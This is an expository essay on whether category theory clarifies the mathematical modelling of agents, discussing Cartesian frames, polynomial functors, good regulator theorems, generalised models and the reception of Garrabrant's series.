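A map from one polynomial to another translates outputs forward and inputs backward, and the backward translation may depend on the output. If the available inputs never change, the polynomial is a single term Xyˢ, where the exponent stands for the set S. A map from Xyˢ to Yyᴿ consists of a function X → Y and, for each x in X, a function R → S. This is exactly a lens, so polynomials extend lenses to interfaces whose available inputs can change.

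In this setting, agents and environments are both systems with interfaces, and an arrangement specifies which outputs reach which inputs. Spivak's example is a video call, where muting someone changes who can hear whom. Two systems in an arrangement are easy to exchange because they are the same kind of thing, but reversing all the maps doesn't give back the same category. An interface doesn't specify any possible worlds, so we can't tell what its agent could guarantee until we add the other systems and the outcomes we care about.

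### A machine and an interpretation

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci begin with a physical system and ask when an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs. Their central notion, the interpretation map, assigns a belief to each state of the system. When an input changes the system's state, the old belief and the input must justify the belief assigned to the new state.

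*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) revisits Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. It notes that the original proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, and proves a different version that covers all regulators.

In this setup, the agent has a set of states X and the environment has a set of states Y. At each step the agent's state determines an action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent updates its state. An observer picks a good set G of pairs (x, y) to represent the agent's goal. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the system never leaves once it is inside.

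We can try this on a thermostat whose heater is on or off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C or above and on at 19 °C or below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Suppose the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C. The system can cycle through (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20) forever without leaving that range, so these four pairs form a suitable R.

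The belief assigned to a state x is the set of environment states that R pairs with it:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when it is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off. These beliefs update consistently. When it is on, the next reading should be 20 or 21 °C. A reading of 21 switches it off, and the belief for that state includes 21. A reading of 20 leaves it on with the belief "19 or 20", which is less precise than the reading but doesn't contradict it. The definition allows this loss of information.

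The main theorem states that an agent is a good regulator, with sets G and R, exactly when it has consistent beliefs given by ψ, considers at least one environment state possible in some state of its own, and always believes that its goal is met. The proof matches the conditions one by one. For instance, the system stays in R exactly when the beliefs update consistently. The proof needs only sets and functions, although the paper also draws the system in category theorists' diagrams.

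Some of these beliefs are trivial. A doorstop that keeps a door open is a good regulator with a single state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this result and say an observer needn't take the interpretation seriously.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, starts from a related idea in control theory. For example, a light sensor corrects a street lamp's timer until it is right, after which the timer runs by itself. The timer has 24 states, one for each hour of the day, while the world outside has 168, one for each hour of the week. The function μ drops the day of the week, sending each state of the world to a state of the timer. Moving the world one hour ahead and then dropping the day gives the same result as dropping the day and then moving the timer one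 hour ahead. Baltieri and colleagues call such a function a model if it also reaches every state of the simpler system.

They prove that a controller models the full system it belongs to if it always eventually succeeds and then runs without needing its inputs. Their main theorem is that every model between two systems that run without inputs gives a consistent interpretation as Bayesian filtering, which means updating beliefs about something that changes. Under this interpretation, the timer's belief at 20:00 is that it is 20:00 on one of the seven days.

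The beliefs here are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues define interpretations in a Markov category, whose maps can behave like random processes, so changing the category lets the same definition cover ordinary Bayesian beliefs. The theorem gives a rather simple kind of belief, like that of the timer, which ignores observations and whose beliefs for different states never overlap. Our thermostat doesn't fit, because it keeps reacting to readings and its two beliefs share 20 °C. The good regulator theorem covers both the timer and the thermostat.

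Unlike a Cartesian frame, this approach gives the agent internal states, feedback and a history. But it describes only one way of behaving and leaves out the rows for options the agent never takes. Virgo and colleagues point out that their definition of regulation treats agent and environment alike, except for a difference in timing that they chose for convenience. We could equally interpret the room as having beliefs about the thermostat, such as that the heater is on whenever the temperature is 19 °C. The observer decides which system to treat as the agent, where its boundary lies and what it is trying to do. To remove the observer, Virgo and colleagues suggest studying every possible division, goal and method at once, and they think category theory would be well suited to this. Cartesian frames already treat divisions in a similar way, but without the goals.

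### Generalised models

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to describe how one model of the world gives way to another. In physics, for example, Newton's model gave way to relativity. A generalised model, as Armstrong defines it in *"Generalised" Models*, is a triple (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, such as temperature, E is a set of possible states, which he calls environments, and Q assigns probabilities to sets of these states. A map between two models is a relation r that links their states. If E₀ and E₁ are sets of states in the first and second models, it must satisfy

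Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁)),

unless the probabilities are undefined.

Suppose one model gives rain a probability of 30%, and a more detailed one gives drizzle 20% and a downpour 10%. Linking rain to both, and sun to sun, satisfies the conditions. Rain's 30% can be divided between drizzle and a downpour, and neither is more probable than rain.

Armstrong relates these models to Cartesian frames with a functor. He takes the models whose features are the agent's options A, the environment's options D and the worlds W, and where each pair (a, d) gives non-zero probability to exactly one world w. Setting a ⋆ d = w turns such a model into a frame. The maps between these models are the relations that come from the two functions of a Chu morphism, together with the identity on W. Every frame and every morphism over W arises this way, so the functor is surjective. It also discards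 the probabilities, so a model in which rain is likely and one in which it is rare can both become C1.

The line between agent and environment therefore depends on which features we label A and D. The general definition of a model does not single out an agent, and swapping agent and environment is a symmetry of this special class but not of generalised models as a whole. The extra generality allows for probabilities and changes in the set of features.

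Armstrong lists as a weakness that his maps don't cover improvements to Q that leave the states unchanged. If we raise the probability of rain from 30% to 50% and link each state to itself, the probability of sun falls from 70% to 50%, which breaks the first condition. So correcting a bad forecast doesn't count as a map, even though learning is a large part of what he wanted to describe. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a response by a category theorist, argues that nobody has yet identified the right maps, and that category theory can do little until someone does. Garrabrant avoided this problem because Chu spaces already had standard maps.

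### Which settings do researchers use now?

Papers from 2026 use several settings, though polynomial functors recur. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses them to compare gene regulatory networks with software agents. It describes an agent by its interface, using Spivak's formula, and leaves out the weights of the neural network inside. *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) also uses polynomial functors, but for workflows in which a language model plans the steps and software then carries them out. Its objects are collections of labelled actions with an order of execution, and its maps preserve the labels and the order. This setting is better suited to studying which steps can run in parallel than what an agent could guarantee.

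Two working papers instead build categories around the agent's architecture. *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (2026) combines a "Mind" category with a description of the agent's body, and calls the result preliminary. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) compares architectures and leaves the environment for a later extension. The proposed extension would give environments the same kinds of structure as agents, adding some of the symmetry that Cartesian frames already have.

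Some researchers who know the categorical tools well also work without them. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) use computational mechanics, which groups histories that lead to the same predictions. They build two models that are dual to each other, one of how observations depend on actions and one of how actions depend on observations. They also build a third model of what the two sides do together.

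In their example, an agent can reset a hidden coin or hold it still, and receives a noisy reading of it each time. The longer the agent holds the coin, the more distinct belief states it can reach, so a model that allows every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But this agent never holds the coin more than twice before resetting it, so a finite model covers everything that actually happens. A Cartesian frame is like the infinite model, because its rows include everything the agent could do.

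## Does category theory clarify or obscure the modelling of agency?

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues know category theory well but built their world models of agents without it. Other researchers think agency is the kind of subject for which category theory works best. They made their case most fully in May 2021, at the online summit of MIRI and the Topos Institute.

### Context over content

The summit brought AI safety researchers together with people who apply category theory outside pure mathematics. The organisers asked Hirsh, a category theorist, to record it. Hirsh writes in the summary that the philosophical ideas at the core of AI safety, such as agency, control and flourishing, don't yet have good mathematical versions. Category theory seems suited to them because it "emphasizes context over content" and has worked well for structures that numbers and other simple measures describe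 badly.

If a number measured an agent's strength, any two agents would be either ranked or equal. But there is no morphism in either direction between the frame of the student who could still have copied her classmate's answers and the frame of the student who knows that her teacher is demanding. A theory built on maps can leave such pairs unranked, but so can one that compares lists of ensurable sets, because neither list need contain the other.

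Category theorists try to write definitions that don't depend on how someone has written a situation down. In their review of *Categories for the Working Philosopher*, a 2017 essay collection edited by Elaine Landry, Kapulkin and Teh describe the rule behind this, which is that one shouldn't look inside two objects to decide whether they are the same.

The categorical definition of "ensurable" follows the rule. An agent can ensure S if there is a morphism to its frame from 1ₛ, the frame whose agent has one option and whose environment picks a world in S. The definition mentions no particular row or column. Biextensionally equivalent frames have morphisms in both directions, so a morphism from 1ₛ to one can be composed with a morphism to the other, and their agents can ensure the same sets. But this result is just as quick to see from the table, since a duplicate row lies inside S exactly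 when the original does. Both versions also still depend on W, which affects the answer far more than duplicate rows do.

A better argument is that someone who sets up a category has to decide how its objects compare before saying much about what they are. Carette (2024), in *Modelling with categories*, a thread on a discussion server for category theorists, asks what we can learn about a class of things by studying the category they form. For frames, the answer is fairly good. Garrabrant defined what it is for one agent to be stronger than another, or part of it, without ever defining an agent. From the category's product he learned which agent results when the environment chooses between two games, and that agent turned out to be able to observe which game it is in. This connected observing with facing two games at once, which had looked like separate ideas.

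*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, the ninth post of the series, gives many equivalent definitions of each kind of subagent. As with the eight definitions of observability, this agreement makes it less likely that a definition is an accident of wording. The post also describes the difference between the two kinds in plain terms. An agent that has made a commitment has fewer options than before, while a member of a team has less refined ones. For example, a football team's option settles what every player does, and a single player's option settles only a small part of that.

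### Answering a question with a question

Hirsh noticed that in the summit's conversations, someone working on AI safety would pose a problem, and someone else, often a category theorist, would question its main concept instead of trying to solve the problem. In one exchange, a safety researcher wanted to control AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the other person asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. In another, a researcher worried about an AI that pursues a single goal without limit, and the other person asked whether a large corporation maximising its profits already does this.

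Frames can answer the thermostat question. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and each world specifies the temperature and whether the heater is on. If we give the thermostat only the rule its maker chose, its frame has a single row, so it controls nothing. The room controls the heater, because in the transposed table the heater is on throughout one row and off throughout the other.

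Suppose we give the thermostat all four rules that its maker could have chosen. The table then has the same pattern as C2, with the heater in place of the umbrella and a cold room in place of rain. The thermostat now controls the heater, and the room no longer does, because some rules would leave the heater off in a cold room. What controls the heater therefore depends on which alternatives we count, so a researcher's claim about control is incomplete without them.

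Taking the concept apart helped in this case, but it used only the definition of control and two small tables, with no maps between frames. It also did not solve the original problem for the researcher who asked about controlling AI.

Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but admitted that it must be frustrating "to be heckled in this way". In most of the conversations Hirsh heard, the category theorists questioned a concept but did not explicitly try to go on to offer tools for the problem.

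Hirsh defends the habit with examples from the history of mathematics. People once assumed that any description defines a set, but mathematicians replaced this assumption with explicit rules for building sets after Russell showed that "the set of all sets that don't contain themselves" leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians also dropped the natural assumption that every set of points has a volume, and now specify which sets do. They did so because one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, which would be impossible if each piece had a volume that stayed the same when it moved. Hirsh suggests treating truth, intelligence and control similarly, by dropping the assumption that they make sense everywhere and adding structure that serves the same purpose. One of Hirsh's examples is a talk in which Garrabrant gave up Pearl's fixed variables and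 made the choice of variables part of the theory.

These examples are reasons to question concepts, but not particularly to use category theory. Mathematicians had repaired both set theory and the theory of volume before category theory existed, and Garrabrant presented finite factored sets without it.

### What readers needed

The strongest evidence that agent theorists can do without the language of category theory is Rohin Shah's summary of the whole series. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, left out the category theory and discussed what the operations meant. He explained control, observation, subagents, commitments and time in ordinary words, along with most of the results about them.

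Shah dropped the vocabulary of category theory but kept the maps. He described a morphism as an "interface" that lets one agent take another's place, and stated in words the condition that both ways of computing the resulting world must agree. He also thought most of the interesting content lay in the relationships between different ways of dividing up the same worlds, an emphasis he shared with category theory.

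Shah omitted the general definition of a subagent, which he found too unintuitive, and described the two main kinds of subagent separately. In his example, Alice either cooks a meal or eats out. We can see her as a team, in which one part decides between cooking and eating out and another picks the recipe or the restaurant. We can also see her as a choice between two agents, one that picks a recipe and one that picks a restaurant. Shah left out Garrabrant's claim that both kinds are special cases of one concept. He could have kept it by using Garrabrant's other definition, in which a subagent plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options.

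Shah likes to test a foundational theory by asking whether one can explain its key results without esoteric notation, and he thought this one did very well. He mostly didn't read the proofs, but for many of the theorems he could reconstruct arguments that convinced him, though less firmly than a proof should. He counted this in favour of the theory. It is also evidence that readers don't need category theory to understand it.

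Other readers had trouble with the mathematics before the series introduced its categorical definitions. One wrote that he read the mathematics of the opening post several times without getting the idea, and understood it only after seeing some examples. Another translated the definitions into statements about rows and columns. The opening post mentions category theory only briefly and doesn't use it to define control and observation, so these reactions are about formal definitions in general. Still, the later posts seem to have lost readers. The list of related posts beneath *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* shows 157 points for the opening post, 43 for the third and 34 for the seventh. Most long series lose readers, so category theory may not be the cause.

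Some of the difficulty came from the borrowed notation. Logicians write the dual of C as C with a raised ⊥, which Garrabrant called "horrible notation". A raised symbol usually marks the set that functions start from. For example, there are 4² functions from a set of two elements to a set of four. A reader would therefore expect the notation to mean the maps from ⊥ to C, but the agent options of the dual correspond to the maps from C to ⊥, one for each column of C. Garrabrant avoided this confusion by using a star, but he kept other oddities, such as discussing an operation called a product under the heading of additive operations.

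The abstraction also hid a mistake. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* originally claimed, with the proof "trivial", that the agent of a sum controls exactly what one or the other of the two original agents controls. Ramana Kumar, who was formalising the theory, posted a counterexample made of two small tables. The umbrella commitments also refute the claim. An agent that has committed to carrying its umbrella and one that has committed to leaving it at home each control nothing, but the agent of their sum controls whether there is an umbrella. Garrabrant deleted the claim and blamed "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs".

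A close look at the maps could also have given reason to doubt the claim. A sum is defined by the maps out of it, whereas control depends on the maps into it, so the definition does not support the claim. A product is defined by the maps into it, and the corresponding claim for products, that the agent controls exactly what both original agents control, is true.

At the end of the series, Garrabrant wrote that he wasn't especially proficient in category theory, and that someone who was could rewrite the whole framework and make it much better. If he was right, some of the obscurity came from how he used category theory rather than from category theory itself.

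### An elimination test

One way to find out how much the theory relies on category theory is to see which results can be proved without it. For example, Garrabrant proved, with and without category theory, that nothing is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option.

The proof with tables is short. If the agent can observe S, no column contains both worlds inside S and worlds outside it. If the agent can control S, every column contains both. So the agent can't both observe and control S if the table has at least one column.

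In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant proves the theorem again with maps. Observing S now means that the frame is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, where C₀ contains only worlds in S and C₁ only worlds outside it. The proof then has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent can also ensure S. Then there is a morphism from 1ₛ to the product. The product has a morphism to C₁, and composing the two gives a morphism from 1ₛ to C₁.
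2. If C₁ had a column, this morphism would match a world in S with a world in that column, which is outside S. The two worlds have to be equal, so C₁ has no columns.
3. If the agent can ensure the complement of S as well, the same argument shows that C₀ has no columns. A product's columns are those of its two parts, so the whole frame has none.

This proof isn't long, but it relies on the product definition of observability. Garrabrant needed a three-part argument to show that this definition agrees with the original. He calls the new theorem slightly stronger, because it also shows that the agent in the exceptional case has at least one option. The table proof shows this too, since an agent without options can't control anything.

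The other main results need category theory to very different degrees.

| Result | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing is both controllable and observable | tables |
| An agent that observes two things observes every "and", "or" and "not" of them | tables |
| As its earlier choices move into the environment, an agent loses control and gains observations | tables |
| One can reach any subagent by a commitment followed by joining a team | tables |
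| A subagent of a subagent is a subagent | shorter with maps |
| Results about agents have mirror images about environments | shorter with maps |
| A sum's agent is the weakest that is at least as strong as both | hard to state without maps |
| A team's environment contains every way of fitting its members' tables together | hard to state without maps |
| Flow formulas true of an agent stay true of every stronger one | hard to state without maps |

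Few results belong to the middle group. The fact that a product's agent can ensure exactly what both original agents can falls outside it, because that proof also takes only one line. Each row of the product is a row of one table followed by a row of the other, so it lies inside S exactly when both parts do. By contrast, the result about subagents of subagents is much easier to prove with maps, because the definition in terms of games requires us to combine two games into one and track duplicate rows and columns at every step.

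Even the last group requires little category theory. A morphism is a pair of functions that satisfy an equation, and one can define and compose such pairs without using the word "category". The maps and their composition are hard to do without, but the general theorems of category theory play a small part in what Garrabrant proves about agents. Cook, in *Applied category theory*, describes this as normal. Applied mathematicians rarely solve a problem by quoting a theorem about categories. Thinking in categories helps them notice symmetries and inconsistencies, and the category theory may then disappear from the work.

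The test is also somewhat unfair to category theory. Once we know a result is true, we can often find an elementary proof, so the table above shows what a reader needs, not what Garrabrant needed to find the results. He had the table definitions of control and observation first, so he didn't need maps to find those. But he might not have thought of splitting an observer into a product without knowing what products were.

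### The atmosphere and the umbrella

A more serious objection is that frames, however one presents them, take it as given that the agent can choose freely among its options. Shah illustrates this with a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets either melt or don't.

| Atmosphere | Ice melts | Ice doesn't melt |
|---|---|---|
| trap sunlight | hot | neutral |
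| let it escape | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can trap sunlight to ensure that the world is at least neutral, or let sunlight escape to prevent it from being hot. It controls nothing, because both rows contain "neutral". Shah says nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, but that the example helps readers notice the rule behind the definitions.

The example becomes more troubling if the description of each world includes both whether the atmosphere traps sunlight and whether the ice melts. Each of the four cells then contains a different world, and the table has exactly the pattern of C1. The atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight just as the person without a window controls whether they have an umbrella. A definition that uses only the pattern of the table could not count the person as an agent without also counting the atmosphere as one.

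Maps can't distinguish the two cases, because renaming the worlds turns every map for one into a map for the other. To tell them apart, we would have to look at how each "choice" comes about. The person has memories and expectations, and might pack differently after a different forecast. That information is inside the agent. The rule that Kapulkin and Teh describe is not to look there, and a frame doesn't contain the information anyway.

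One reader of the opening post asked where the agent's freedom was supposed to be if prior causes determine everything it does. Shah's summary gives the usual answer, that frames describe what agency looks like to someone who is deciding, so they don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. They are appropriate if we have already chosen to treat part of the world as capable of choice.

Another reader pointed out that the laws of physics don't seem to let different states merge into one. If so, then in a complete physical description, different choices would always lead to different worlds. Suppose every cell of a table contains a different world and the agent has at least two options, a₀ and a₁. If S varied between columns, the row for "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁" would have to contain a world from row a₀ and another from row a₁, which is impossible because no two rows share a world. The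 agent therefore can't observe anything that varies between columns. In C2, for example, the person can observe rain only because the worlds don't record what the person would have done if the sun had been shining.

So the definition of observation is useful only when the worlds leave out some of the agent's own workings. That is reasonable for a theory of choice seen from the inside, but awkward for one that grew out of a concern with agents that are part of their world. Garrabrant also called it a major open problem to combine frames with logical uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished a calculation. A frame assumes that each of its worlds could happen, but a wrong answer to a sum couldn't be right in any of them.

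Garrabrant replies to the objection about agency that he meant frames only to describe options. Facts about what an agent wants or will do could come later. *Cartesian Frames* presents the theory to philosophers as "a step back" from the usual work on evaluating acts, to look at the acts themselves. This narrower aim is a fair answer to the complaint that frames don't pick out the real agents. A theory can describe what follows from a set of options without identifying who has them, just as probability theory can describe how fair coins behave without identifying which coins are fair.

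The reply limits what the theory can do for AI safety, where people often want to know whether a system is an agent. Shah warns readers not to expect a result about how to find agents inside a neural network. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said he had opinions in both directions about whether this kind of research would be useful. He kept returning to it because he ran into the same confusions about time and where an agent ends when he thought about more direct safety questions.

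### The wider dispute

Mathematicians and philosophers have similar disagreements about applying category theory in other fields. Barton's (2020) review of *Categories for the Working Philosopher*, edited by Elaine Landry, recommends the collection but doubts that it is accessible to a general audience, as its preface promises. Barton thinks readers need at least a first course in category theory to appreciate it. He also regrets that many of the essays treat set theory as a rival to category theory, when the two subjects have helped each other. Garrabrant's proofs use both freely.

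Two essays in the collection are directly relevant to agents. In one, according to Barton, Spivak argues that category theory should be a tool for scientists who want conceptual clarity, rather than a language they have to work in. In the other, Landry criticises philosophers who draw conclusions about what exists from the mathematical form of a theory. Her warning applies to the atmosphere, which the mathematics of frames treats like a person with an umbrella. We learn something about frames from this, but nothing about the atmosphere.

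Kapulkin and Teh found that the essays on pure mathematics and logic shared the message of following the rule against looking inside objects ever more thoroughly. They found no such message in the essays on physics, biology and other applications, where much of the work lay in choosing which parts of a subject to treat categorically, and how abstractly. Garrabrant had to make the same kind of choice. The standard morphisms of Chu spaces suit what an agent can guarantee much better than what it can observe, and he could not have learned this in advance from any general principle of category theory.

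Some people inside the field are also sceptical. In *ACT pedagogy and hype*, another thread on the category theorists' server, Downes (2024) quotes Patrick Nicodemus, who thinks category theory deserves more scrutiny in machine learning, engineering and the modelling of systems than in algebraic topology or the theory of programming languages. Mathematicians have plenty of evidence that it works in its established areas, but much less that it works elsewhere.

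A similar complaint appears in a popular introduction to category theory on the forum where Garrabrant posted, although its writer expects the applications to succeed in the end. The introduction presents a category as a graph, such as a map of flights between airports, with a rule for when two routes count as the same. When a reader asked what this offers that graph theory doesn't, the writer said he had not yet seen a really compelling answer. He thought many applications put a subject into categorical language and then did little with it. One commenter replied that trying to put an idea into categorical language was still a good check, because an idea that was hard to express that way had often turned out to contain an error.

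The theory of Cartesian frames does more than restate its subject, since it includes theorems about control, observation and subagents. But most of the theorems about control and observation need only tables, so they are weak evidence that category theory in particular is useful.

Applied category theory has since grown. Wolchover (2026), in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, reports that more than 100 mathematicians have taken it up, and that "skepticism abounds". Climate scientists haven't adopted it, partly because their models already work well enough and rebuilding them on new principles would take a lot of effort. The field has done better in epidemiology, where a team including the mathematician John Baez has written StockFlow, software that lets specialists model different aspects of an outbreak and then combine their models. Few epidemiologists use it yet.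 Wolchover also describes Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded project whose category theorists want to build formal models of systems such as power grids for AI to practise on.

In these projects, category theory helps people combine models of things they can already measure. An epidemiologist can compare a combined model with the course of a real outbreak. Agent theorists have no established model to replace, which makes it easy for them to try a new language, but they also have no comparable record to check it against. Hirsh saw the need for a check and suggested a second summit, where both groups would apply a few of the abstractions from the first and find out whether any were useful.
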